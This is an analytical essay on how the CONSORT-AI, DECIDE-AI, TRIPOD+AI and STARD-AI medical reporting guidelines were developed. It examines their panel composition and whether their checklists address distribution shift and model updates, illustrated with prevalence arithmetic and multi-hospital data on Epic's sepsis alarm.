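CONSORT-AI's organisers chose voters from the survey panel, whereas the planned STARD-AI meeting was to consist of the project team and the steering committee. To stop anyone dominating, its facilitators would go round the group until everyone had run out of comments, and only then open the discussion. Outside experts could put an item on the agenda or reject it, but the people running the project would decide everything else. Members of a small meeting can misread a guideline's purpose. A steering committee is less likely to do this with its own guideline, but this arrangement also removes a check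 on the organisers' preferences.

Sounderajah and colleagues report in the STARD-AI guideline that over 240 people from several countries took part in the Delphi process. After a consensus meeting, the steering committee finalised the checklist. Eighteen of its items are new or modified from STARD 2015. They cover how researchers handled their datasets, what the AI test is and how they evaluated it, and algorithmic bias and fairness.

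### The time from announcement to publication

| Guideline | First announced | Published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI | October 2019 | September 2020 | 11 months |
| DECIDE-AI | February 2021 | May 2022 | 15 months |
| TRIPOD+AI | April 2019 | April 2024 | 5 years |
| STARD-AI | June 2020 | September 2025 | 5 years 3 months |

The starting dates are those of short notices in medical journals: *DECIDE-AI* (2021), Collins and Moons's *Reporting of artificial intelligence prediction models* (2019) for TRIPOD+AI, and *Developing specific reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies assessing AI interventions* (2020) for STARD-AI. These dates are imprecise, because a team may have worked for some time before announcing its project. The STARD-AI team had finished its literature review five months before its notice appeared.

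Consulting the experts took only about a quarter of the five years between TRIPOD+AI's announcement and its publication. The first survey came two years after the announcement, a period that included the start of the pandemic. The two survey rounds and the meeting took less than 15 months. The journal accepted the paper 18 months later and published it three months after that.

In June 2021, the STARD-AI team expected to publish in the third quarter of that year, but published four years late. The candidate items were based on literature and opinions from early 2020. Newer ideas could still be added, because panellists could suggest items during the survey and the steering committee worked on the text afterwards.

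OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than five months after the TRIPOD+AI consensus meeting and more than a year before the guideline came out. Collins and colleagues state that they did not consider large language models during development and that the guideline is mainly for models that do not generate text or images, though they add that many of its principles still apply. The team almost certainly knew about ChatGPT while preparing the paper, but adding items on language models would have meant consulting the panel again. Other groups have since written separate guidelines for these models.

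Meanwhile, companies were selling AI to hospitals. By 5 December 2025, less than three months after STARD-AI appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,357 AI devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026). Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths and readmissions. Producing the checklists faster would not have fixed this, because a company that runs no trial has no trial results to report.

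DECIDE-AI has also dated because its steering group believed that AI would support human judgement, not replace it, at least for the foreseeable future. Much of the checklist concerns the people using the system. According to a trade-news report by Blake (2026), *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast-screening scans with no direct review by a radiologist. The checklist's item on users' agreement with the system's recommendations would hardly apply to an early study of such software.

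### Whether broad agreement has to be slow

The main argument for wide consultation is that a checklist is useful only if people who did not help write it are willing to follow it. *Predicting non-muscle invasive bladder cancer outcomes using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, attributes some of the poor reporting in medical AI to a gap between the developers of guidelines and everyone else. It cites three eye-disease trials, published after CONSORT-AI by investigators who had not helped write that guideline, that met between 37% and 78% of its items. Among three studies of a kidney condition in children, the one that scored best on two other tools came from the group that had designed them.

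This evidence is weak because it comes from only three trials, and people naturally do well on a test they wrote themselves. The review's most important recommendation is that journals make the guidelines compulsory, which could work regardless of who was on the panel.

One argument for broad consultation is that it improves the list of items. The DECIDE-AI panel's answers led to nine items that the organisers had not thought of. Many guideline developers do much less. *Methodology and reporting quality of reporting guidelines*, a review of 60 guidelines published from 2010 onwards, found that more than 30% reported no consensus process and only 58% had reviewed the literature. Compared with these, DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI were developed carefully.

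Consulting widely does not have to take five years. DECIDE-AI involved 151 experts and appeared 15 months after its announcement. TRIPOD+AI surveyed somewhat more people and took four times as long, but most of the extra time came before the first survey and after the last vote. The delay is therefore a better argument for starting the survey sooner and publishing the result faster than for using smaller panels.

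How much a delay matters also depends on the item. Collins and colleagues report that many of the 2015 items needed little or no change, and they still recommend the 2015 explanatory paper for most of the checklist. Readers of a prediction study will always need to know where the data came from and how the researchers defined the outcome. Delay mainly affects items on new subjects, which a high threshold also tends to exclude. If experts still disagree about a hazard when they vote, an item on it will probably fail and stay off the list until the next revision, even if they reach agreement a month later.

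Working faster does not solve that problem, since the DECIDE-AI group worked quickly and still left out trust. Lowering the threshold would admit more new topics, but it would weaken the claim that every item is essential. A simpler remedy would be to publish the items that narrowly failed in an optional second list and set a date to vote on them again. The DECIDE-AI team already had the ratings and comments needed to do this.

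Vasey and colleagues expect to revise DECIDE-AI, and Collins and colleagues expect to revise TRIPOD+AI, partly because of generative models. If a revision of TRIPOD+AI had begun the day it was published and taken as long as the last one, it would appear in 2029.

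## Who sat on the panels

Teams in three English cities led all five guidelines. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI came from Birmingham, DECIDE-AI from Oxford, TRIPOD+AI from Oxford and Utrecht, and STARD-AI from Imperial College London. Every team invited experts from other countries and professions, partly through its own contacts.

### Countries

Collins and colleagues give the most detailed figures, for the two survey rounds of TRIPOD+AI.

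| Region | First round (170 people) | Second round (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 100 | 123 |
| of whom UK | 52 | 70 |
| North America | 51 | 56 |
| Asia | 13 | 10 |
| Australasia | 4 | 7 |
| South America | 2 | 3 |
| Africa | 0 | 1 |

The UK, the US, the Netherlands and Canada supplied 126 people in the first round and 145 in the second. Between rounds the panel grew by 30 people and the number from the UK grew by 18, while the number from Asia fell. The organisers had invited more people for the second round, including some whom others had recommended, and people tend to recommend colleagues they know. The survey was also available only in English. Of the 28 people at the consensus meeting, 13 belonged to British institutions, one worked in Africa, at the University of Cape Town, and none worked in Asia or South America.

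DECIDE-AI's panel came from 18 countries, but Vasey and colleagues admit that it was skewed towards Europe and especially the UK. Of the 123 people who completed the first round, the steering group had recommended 83, 21 had volunteered, 12 had written papers that the team found in its literature search, and other panellists had recommended seven. The open call for volunteers, an obvious way to recruit beyond the organisers' acquaintances, made the skew worse because 25 of the 30 people who came forward were from Europe, including the UK.

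Liu and colleagues cite seven recent randomised trials in the introduction to CONSORT-AI, and six of them took place in China. None of those six trials' first authors is among the guideline's 40 authors, though some may have answered the survey. Very few people had run a randomised trial of AI by 2019, and those who had could have told the group which details they had struggled to record.

Where panellists come from also matters for distribution shift. Many hospitals in poorer countries will probably buy models built on other countries' patients, so their staff would have had a good deal to say about how models perform on unfamiliar data, and one panellist from Africa cannot represent them.

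### Professions

In TRIPOD+AI's first round, where people could name more than one field, 70 named statistics and data science, 69 AI or machine learning, 50 clinical work and 40 epidemiology. Two named ethics, and one did in the second round. Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, attended the consensus meetings for CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD+AI, so three guidelines drew on the same person for much of their ethical expertise.

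The DECIDE-AI team did more to recruit from a range of groups. Before recruiting anyone, it listed 20 groups it wanted on the panel, including hospital managers, psychologists, the bodies that pay for healthcare, and specialists in human factors, who study how people work with equipment. It found at least one person for each. Clinicians and engineers still outnumbered the rest, so the team also calculated each group's ratings separately to see whether a small group disagreed strongly with the panel as a whole.

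Neither TRIPOD+AI's list of fields nor DECIDE-AI's 20 groups has a category for AI safety research, computer security, or the hospital staff who keep deployed software running. The affiliations listed in the TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and STARD-AI papers include no AI safety institute, security team or hospital IT department. The closest category in TRIPOD+AI is technology development or implementation. Two people chose it in the first round, and nobody is recorded as choosing it in the second.

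A few people did have relevant experience. Ibrahim Habli, one of DECIDE-AI's credited contributors, is a safety engineer at the University of York. Mark Sendak, who contributed to DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD+AI, had helped build and introduce a sepsis alarm at Duke University's hospitals. Andrew Beam, who voted on CONSORT-AI and was in TRIPOD+AI's steering group, had co-written an article on altering medical images to fool AI systems. Liu and colleagues also report that safety came up repeatedly in the survey comments and at the meeting, especially the fear of errors that doctors cannot easily detect.

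Still, a handful of specialists can only propose an item, because a large majority has to agree that it is essential before it is accepted. The absence of staff who maintain the software is probably the more serious gap. If a laboratory changes the units in which it reports a blood test, a model that uses the result may start giving wrong predictions. The hospital's software team will probably hear about it first, and the researchers who tested the model may have moved on to another project by then.

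### Patients, regulators and editors

All the teams consulted patients, but at different stages. The STARD-AI team held its focus group before it chose the candidate items, partly to find problems that its literature review and expert survey had missed. According to the protocol by Sounderajah and colleagues, the participants had already said they were interested in discussing digital health and AI. DECIDE-AI included patients in its survey panel, and one patient representative, Peter Wheatstone, was among the 16 people who voted on the final items. He also edited the wording and reviewed the explanatory text.

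TRIPOD+AI's organisers met their patient group after the second survey round, when the checklist was nearly complete. Collins and colleagues report that they then revised the draft to make it clearer. Three members of the group later became co-authors. One of them had already served on a panel awarding British public money for AI in healthcare, and had received consultancy fees from companies including Roche. Someone with that background can follow a technical argument and debate with professors, but is hardly typical of the patients whose scans the software will analyse.

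Regulators took part. Johan Ordish, who then worked for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of drugs and medical devices, voted on DECIDE-AI and attended the TRIPOD+AI meeting. He later moved to the drug company Roche. Bruce Campbell chaired the DECIDE-AI meeting while he was a non-executive director of the MHRA. The DECIDE-AI team matched its first list of items to the information that regulators commonly request. It then decided not to mention any particular regulatory process, because the rules differ between countries and scientific evaluation has a somewhat different purpose from regulation.

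Journal editors also attended the meetings, and their journals published the resulting guidelines. Wim Weber of *The BMJ* voted on DECIDE-AI, and Elizabeth Loder, the journal's head of research, attended the TRIPOD+AI meeting. *The BMJ* published both guidelines. João Monteiro, chief editor of *Nature Medicine*, voted on CONSORT-AI. His journal published it, but he took no part in the decision to accept it.

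It makes sense to involve editors because they can require authors to use a checklist. But an editor who helped write one may be slower to ask whether it is too long or leaves something out. Both papers in *The BMJ* went through external peer review, which partly reduces that concern.

### Companies and funders

Every guideline's panel included people from companies. The 31 CONSORT-AI voters included one employee each from Google, Salesforce, AstraZeneca and Pinpoint Science, as well as Hugh Harvey of the consultancy Hardian Health. Blocking an item took seven votes, so these five could not have done it alone.

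People who ran, part-owned or worked for companies had more weight at the DECIDE-AI meeting, where they made up at least five of the 16 voters. Campbell Rogers was chief medical officer of HeartFlow, which makes software for analysing heart scans. Suchi Saria headed Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company, and also worked at Johns Hopkins University. Daniel Ting had co-founded EyRIS, which makes software for reading eye scans. Bart Geerts was chief executive of a company in Amsterdam, and Lauren Morgan owned a human-factors consultancy. Four votes could block an item, so these five could have kept any item off the list by voting together.

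Nothing suggests that they did. Their businesses are different, and Vasey and colleagues declare their interests. The group said it left out interpretability and trust because nobody agrees on how to measure them, a reason academics could share. But because the vote was anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether company staff voted differently from everyone else. Publishing the totals for each type of participant would answer the question, although in a group of 16 it might reveal how individuals voted.

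STARD-AI's nine-person project team included an engineer from Google Health. The wider steering committee had members from Google Health, its sister company DeepMind, and Optum, a health-services company. Under the protocol, these two groups would hold the final meeting, so company employees would help decide the guideline's contents.

Companies know things that a panel needs, such as how often they change a product and why. They also bear much of the burden of disclosure. CONSORT-AI's undemanding item on access suits them, but it would probably be much the same if no company had taken part, because a reporting guideline cannot force anyone to release code.

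Public bodies, universities and charities provided most of the direct funding. The Wellcome Trust, Research England, Health Data Research UK and the Alan Turing Institute, all British, funded CONSORT-AI. Cancer Research UK and British, Dutch and Flemish research funders supported TRIPOD+AI's authors. The IDEAL Collaboration, which developed a framework for evaluating new operations, supported DECIDE-AI. Peter McCulloch, DECIDE-AI's senior author, declared that the device maker Medtronic had given Oxford University an unrestricted educational grant for IDEAL, which is an indirect link to industry. Vasey and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the work.

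TRIPOD+AI's declaration of interests is confusing. It begins with a standard denial of any financial relationship with organisations that might have an interest in the work, but then discloses that co-author Ben Glocker works part-time for HeartFlow and Kheiron, which makes software for reading mammograms, and holds stock options in both. Glocker took part in the survey but not the consensus meeting.

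### The same people on several panels

The table below lists eleven people who worked on at least two of the four projects. "Core" means a guideline's paper names the person as an author or a member of its steering or working group. "Wider panel" means the paper credits them only for taking part in the survey or reviewing the draft.

| Person | CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI | DECIDE-AI | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
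|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Collins, University of Oxford | Core | Core | Core | Core |
| Alastair Denniston, University of Birmingham | Core | Core | Core | Core |
| Xiaoxuan Liu, University of Birmingham | Core | Core | Core | Core |
| Hugh Harvey, Hardian Health | Core | Wider panel | Core | Core |
| Melissa McCradden, Hospital for Sick Children | Core | Core | Core | – |
| Robert Golub, formerly of *JAMA* | Core | – | Core | Core |
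| Bilal Mateen, Wellcome Trust | – | Core | Core | Core |
| Johan Ordish, formerly of the MHRA | – | Core | Core | Core |
| Andrew Beam, Harvard University | Core | Wider panel | Core | – |
| Lauren Oakden-Rayner, University of Adelaide | Core | Wider panel | Core | – |
| Karel Moons, UMC Utrecht | – | Wider panel | Core | Core |

Half of the 28 people at the TRIPOD+AI meeting were in the core group of at least one of the other projects. The survey panels overlapped too, and about a quarter of the people credited in DECIDE-AI appear in TRIPOD+AI's list of survey participants. Collins and Moons also co-authored a newer guideline for language models, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025).

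Much of the overlap between panels was deliberate. Vasey and colleagues chose their steering group partly to "ensure a seamless integration with other existing guidelines". The STARD-AI protocol lists notable work on the other AI guidelines as one reason for inviting people to its steering committee.

This has practical benefits. A system may go through a prediction study, a small clinical evaluation and a randomised trial, and its developers would waste a lot of time if each checklist defined the same thing differently. For example, CONSORT-AI requires authors to describe how they assessed and handled "poor quality or unavailable input data". TRIPOD+AI uses the same phrase in item 27a, which covers how users of the finished model should deal with such data. A hospital can therefore compare what the developers recommended with what the trial staff did.

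The same example shows why agreement between the guidelines is weak evidence that they are right. The CONSORT-AI item is the one that passed only on a second vote. TRIPOD+AI's organisers used CONSORT-AI as a source of candidate items, and six of the people at their meeting had voted in Birmingham. An item that appears in both checklists is therefore closer to one group's opinion stated twice than to two groups reaching the same conclusion separately. Omissions can spread the same way, and are harder to notice because nobody has to justify them in print.

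The overlap helps settle definitions but doesn't help find gaps. Making the wording consistent takes two or three people who know the other checklists, not half the people at the meeting, and they could do it as non-voting advisers.

### Whether the membership changes the result

Experimental evidence from another part of healthcare suggests that panel membership affects Delphi ratings. For *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings in a two-round Delphi survey* (1999), Campbell, Hann and colleagues asked British family doctors and health-service managers to rate 240 possible measures of the quality of primary care. The managers gave higher ratings than the doctors. After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the whole panel's ratings or only those of their own profession. In the second round, the ratings of people who had seen the whole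 panel's moved towards those of the other profession.

The effect may differ in size for an AI checklist, which is a different task, but the experiment suggests that a lopsided panel can influence a survey in two ways. The largest group has the most votes, and its views also dominate the summary that everyone else sees before voting again. TRIPOD+AI's organisers gave second-round participants the combined ratings from the first round, in which about three quarters of respondents came from the UK, the US, the Netherlands and Canada.

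TRIPOD+AI's item on patient and public involvement narrowly failed in the survey. Only three of the 200 second-round respondents gave patient representation or engagement as a field. If all 200 rated the item, about 138 supported it. Seven more patients, all in favour, would have raised the total to 145 out of 207, just over the 70% it needed.

The steering group kept that item anyway. The group would have been less likely to keep one proposed by the people who maintain AI systems in hospitals, because most of its eight members were statisticians or epidemiologists.

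## What the checklists ask about distribution shift

Samuel Finlayson, Suchi Saria and Karandeep Singh, who had worked on a 2021 article about distribution shift, helped develop the guidelines. Finlayson contributed to DECIDE-AI, Saria voted on it, and Singh attended the TRIPOD+AI meeting. In the article's appendix, *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues list 14 questions for a hospital that uses AI, ranging from whether it has bought new scanners to whether a celebrity's diagnosis has changed who comes in for tests.

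The checklists are much less thorough about distribution shift. Except under CONSORT-AI, authors must describe how the data in their study differed from the data used to develop the model. No item requires them to test the model under a change they expect, state where it stops being safe, or plan for changes after the study ends.

### How the data can change

A model predicts an outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, from inputs such as the patient's age, blood results or a scan. Patients at a hospital that later uses the model may differ from those in the study. The childhood cataract system from one of the seven trials behind CONSORT-AI was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues also cite a model for rheumatoid arthritis whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74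 at a public safety-net hospital, which treats people whether or not they can pay. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a perfect model has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

The frequency of the disease may also vary between hospitals or seasons. Models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays did poorly at hospitals with different pneumonia rates, even when trained on images from several sites.

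Equipment or record-keeping can change while the patients stay the same. A model for predicting deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. When US healthcare moved to a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases, one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell in recorded frequency by more than 20%, although patients' health had not changed.

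Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome can change, so that the same readings imply a different risk. In England, a model of heart disease risk became inaccurate over time, probably because more people were taking statins, which lower that risk. Changes in doctors' habits can have a similar effect. A study that Finlayson and colleagues cite found that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a model than the result. If a hospital starts routinely ordering such a test for everyone, the model may overestimate the risk for healthy patients.

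The cause of a drop in performance determines the remedy. Singh, Xia and colleagues describe a standard way of splitting the drop into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different outcomes for the same inputs in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. If the software has mislabelled the inputs, engineers can correct the labels. If a treatment has changed how the inputs relate to the outcome, someone has to update the model.

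### What authors must describe

Three CONSORT-AI items bear on distribution shift. Item 4a (ii) covers entry criteria for input data, 5 (iii) covers poor or missing data, and 4b covers what each site needed to run the system, including devices from a particular manufacturer. The explanation of 4b also covers any adjustment of the algorithm to local data. Liu and colleagues justify 4b on the grounds that algorithms may not generalise outside their development environment, the setting that supplied the training data. Their glossary defines this term, but no item requires authors to describe the environment. Readers of a trial report may therefore learn a lot about the trial hospitals but be unable to compare them with the hospitals that supplied the training data.

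DECIDE-AI fills that gap. Vasey and colleagues warn in their introduction that even small differences between the training data and the patients in a clinical study, which they call dataset shift, can change performance and expose patients to unexpected harm. The term appears in none of the items, but item 4a requires authors to describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm, or cite a description. Item 9a requires the characteristics of the patients in the study, so readers can compare the two groups. Authors must also report significant errors and their apparent causes, so a shift that staff noticed during the study should appear in the paper.

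TRIPOD+AI goes further. Item 16 requires authors to state whether the evaluation data came from a different healthcare setting than the development data, and whether the eligibility criteria, the outcome or the predictors (the model's inputs) differed. Item 20c requires them to compare the distributions of the important predictors and the outcome in the two datasets. Items 12d and 23b cover variation in the model's performance between hospitals or countries. Item 12d also covers variation in the model's parameters, so it is the only item in any of the checklists that deals at all directly with a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

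A team can satisfy item 16 without providing any evidence about another hospital. If it tests its model on patients set aside from its own dataset, it can truthfully answer that there are no differences. Collins and colleagues state in their glossary that evaluation data should represent the population in which doctors will use the model, and item 5a requires authors to discuss how representative their data are. But TRIPOD+AI, like the other guidelines, leaves the choice of test to the researchers.

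*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has the most specific requirements on equipment. Authors must name the manufacturer and model of the devices that captured the data (item 13), describe the acquisition protocol (item 14) and give the technical characteristics of the training, validation and test sets (item 25). Item 28 covers whether the disease is distributed in the data as one would expect among the intended patients. If authors tested the system on an independent dataset, they must assess how that dataset differs from the others (item 29).

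This table lists the items that come closest to exposing each kind of shift.

| What changes | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4a (i), trial patients only | 4a, 9a | 16, 20c | 25, 29 |
| Disease frequency | None | None directly | 20c | 28 |
| Equipment or coding | 4a (ii), 4b, 5 (ii) | 4b | 16 | 13, 14, 25 |
| Relation between inputs and outcome | None | None | 12d | None directly |

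### Tests, limits and plans

A team can test for shift before publishing. With data from ten hospitals, for example, it can build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test case. This method is called internal-external cross-validation. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), which adds brief notes to each item, mentions it as one possible reason for dividing up the data but does not require it. Authors must describe "if and how" they handled differences between hospitals, and report the results only "if examined".

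Item 23b of TRIPOD+AI could require authors who did not test their model under distribution shift to explain why, as CONSORT-AI does for error analysis. The explanation would take one sentence, and the requirement would make it harder to omit the subject.

The closest thing to a request for limits on safe use is also in CONSORT-AI's explanation of its item on errors, where Liu and colleagues write that error cases help to show when, and for which populations, doctors can safely use a system. But the item does not require authors to say when or for whom a system is safe. They could list every error on blurred scans without saying how blurred a scan has to be before staff should ignore the software.

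The item closest to covering later shift is TRIPOD+AI's 27c, on next steps for research. The expanded checklist suggests that authors say whether the model needs further evaluation in other populations or is ready for clinical trials or use. This is useful to other researchers, but a sentence calling for more studies would satisfy the item. A hospital needs more specific guidance, such as which changes in its equipment or patients should prompt a new test of the model.

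### What happens when a disease becomes rarer

Suppose a system flags 85% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). Researchers test it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. A screening programme then buys it for a population where 2% do. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each setting.

| | Specialist clinic | Screening programme |
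|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 170 | 17 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 68% | 15% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. With *p* as the proportion of people who have the disease, the formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

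About two in three positive results are correct in the clinic, compared with about one in seven in the screening programme, although the software is just as good at telling sick people from healthy ones. AUROC would be the same in both settings because it compares people who have the disease with people who do not, regardless of how many there are of each.

STARD-AI's item 28 would expose the problem if the researchers had named screening as the intended use, because they would have to say whether a clinic with 20% prevalence represents the people to be screened. Readers could then work out the rest from the table of test results that item 30 requires. TRIPOD+AI's item 20c would expose the problem only if the researchers had evaluated the model in a screening population. In that case, item 16 might reveal the change of setting, but the differences it lists do not include disease frequency.

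The three CONSORT-AI items would not reveal this problem. Even if every scan were sharp, every machine identical and no data missing, the screening programme would still send 98 healthy people in every 1,000 for further tests.

Models that produce a percentage risk can also be wrong in a new population. If a model correctly gives a clinic patient a 50% risk, someone with an identical scan in the screening programme has a risk of about 7.5%, but the model will still show 50%. A calibration plot compares predicted risks with what happened. The TRIPOD+AI notes describe calibration as part of the expected minimum, but the plot reveals this error only if researchers draw it with data from the new population.

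All this arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the system moves. In hospitals they often do not.

### One company's sepsis alarm in many hospitals

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on 38,455 hospital admissions that found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the alarm caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports this result alongside later ones. In a 2023 study of nine hospitals, the alarm's AUROC ranged from 0.54, which is nearly useless, to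 0.72, which is mediocre.

Disease frequency alone cannot explain that range, because it does not affect AUROC. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of admissions, had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in a hospital full of very ill patients. The two hospitals with the highest AUROCs had sepsis rates of 4.0% and 4.8%. If so, populations that differ in disease frequency often differ in other ways too, and a reader who corrects only for frequency will get the wrong answer.

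Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Epic says 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model first. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the cutoff score at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

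| Site | Type of hospital | Visits with sepsis | Score needed | AUROC | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | One academic centre | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | One academic centre | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | Six academic and community hospitals | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | One safety-net hospital | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

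With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, the formula above predicts that about 6% of flagged patients at MetroHealth would have had sepsis if the two hospitals had differed only in how common sepsis was. The actual figure was 20%, because the alarm raised far fewer false alerts at MetroHealth. The patients differed in other ways too. For example, 72% of sepsis cases at Emory began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

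The differences between hospitals in the score needed could do the most harm. A hospital that copied Emory's setting of 37 when its own patients resembled Michigan's would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, and nothing on the screen would show that the setting was wrong.

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Its AUROC was above Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 at two of the four sites, so performance does not always drop in a new setting. Local adjustment may have helped, but Epic had also changed the type of model and its inputs, and the study cannot separate these effects.

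In a review of 22 studies and more than 2.3 million patients, Patel and colleagues found similarly mixed results across Epic's other products. The index for spotting patients who are getting worse had an average AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic reported, but individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The end-of-life index averaged 0.76, while Epic had reported 0.89. Both 2026 papers concern a single supplier, and the other cases here come from a list that Finlayson and colleagues compiled to illustrate failures. These studies therefore show that large differences between hospitals happen, but not how often they happen across medical AI.

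### Whether a full description is enough

Authors cannot know every hospital that might use their model, but the people who run a hospital know their own patients and machines. On this view, it is enough for a paper to describe its setting completely, because readers can then judge whether the results apply to them. The Alan Turing Institute makes this argument in its online notes on the TRIPOD item about study setting, because patients and disease frequency vary between kinds of care. Sounderajah and colleagues likewise present STARD-AI as an aid to judging whether findings generalise.

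The cataract and arthritis cases partly support this argument. A careful reader would have suspected that results from a pilot study or a university hospital might not hold elsewhere, but no description could have shown how far accuracy would fall.

The sepsis study is a harder test. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and described their sites well, and both Michigan and Oregon are single large academic centres. A reader at a third academic centre would find that half as many flagged patients had sepsis at one of these sites as at the other. The type of hospital also doesn't predict whether a model will do better or worse. The arthritis model did worse at a safety-net hospital, while the sepsis alarm had its highest AUROC at one.

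Authors also describe only what they think is relevant. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, the specificity of a commercial melanoma detector differed by up to 40% depending on whether the skin had surgical marker ink on it. A team that had never considered ink would have had no reason to mention it.

A description can also go out of date. The paper on the intensive care model could have named the hospital's software correctly and still misled anyone who read it after the hospital switched systems. But detailed reporting would have helped in another way. The researchers got the model to work with both systems by changing how they prepared the inputs, and an outside team could do the same only if the paper defined each input precisely.

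Results for each hospital are more useful than a description of each hospital. They reveal differences that nobody had thought to describe and give some idea of how much results might differ at the next hospital. Wong and colleagues reported separate results, but the phrase "if examined" in TRIPOD+AI would have let them publish only a pooled figure. A reasonable objection to requiring separate results is that a hospital with 20 sepsis cases will produce a very uncertain estimate. Authors could deal with that by giving the margin of error, which TRIPOD+AI already requires for performance figures.

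Even then, a buyer could not take the right alert threshold from a table, because the four sites in the sepsis study needed thresholds between 14 and 37. Wong et al. and Patel et al. both recommend that hospitals test these models on their own patients. Finlayson et al. suggest doing this cheaply by running the software silently at first, so that staff can compare its output with patients' outcomes before any doctor acts on it.

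## What the checklists ask about changes to the model

The sepsis alarm that Wong and colleagues tested had already changed twice, once when Epic replaced the original and again when each health system adjusted the new version. A hospital can use a published result only if it knows which software produced the result and whether that software changed during the study. CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD+AI each have items on different kinds of change.

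### Four kinds of change

In local tuning, engineers train a model further on data from the hospital that will use it. If they do this at ten hospitals before a trial, the trial involves ten different models and tests the way of producing them more than any one model.

Recalibration adjusts the risks a model predicts but leaves most of the model unchanged. Suppose engineers built a model using data in which 20% of patients had a condition, and a hospital where 10% have it starts using the model. The odds have dropped from 1:4 to 1:9, so the engineers might multiply every patient's odds by 4/9. A patient's predicted risk of 30% would then become 16%. The ranking of patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but an alarm set to sound above 20% would no longer sound for this patient.

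A new version is a release from the manufacturer that may involve new training data, a different type of model or a bug fix. A continuously learning system changes without such releases, so two patients in the same week may get predictions from slightly different models.

This table shows which items cover each change.

| Change | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tuning | 4b | 11, if during the study | 12f and 24, if the evaluation prompted it |
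| Recalibration | 4b or 5 (i) | 11, if during the study | 12f and 24, if the evaluation prompted it |
| New version | 5 (i) | 4a and 11 | None directly |
| Continuous learning | Deliberately excluded | 11, in effect | None directly |

### What authors must report

Item 5 (i) of CONSORT-AI reads in full, "State which version of the AI algorithm was used." In their explanation, Liu and colleagues also ask authors to state whether earlier studies cited in support of the trial used the same version, whether the version changed during the trial and, if it did, what changed and why. Where possible, authors should give a regulatory reference, such as the unique device identifier, which changes when the manufacturer updates the device. An author who follows only the checklist could name one version and never mention a mid-trial update.

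Local tuning comes under the explanation of item 4b, but authors do not have to report how well each site's model then performed.

TRIPOD+AI covers updating in two items, which apply only to studies that evaluate a model. Item 12f requires authors to describe any updating "arising from the model evaluation", for all patients or for particular groups or settings. Item 24 requires them to report the updated model itself and its subsequent performance, whereas CONSORT-AI lets authors just name the new model.

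Item 24 covers only updates "arising from the model evaluation", so it does not cover a new release that a manufacturer happens to send during the study. It also doesn't specify which patients authors should use to measure the updated model's performance. A team that recalibrates a model on 500 patients and then checks it on the same 500 will almost always find an improvement. The TRIPOD+AI glossary defines evaluation data as separate from training data, so a careful author would use new patients, but the item contains no reminder to do so.

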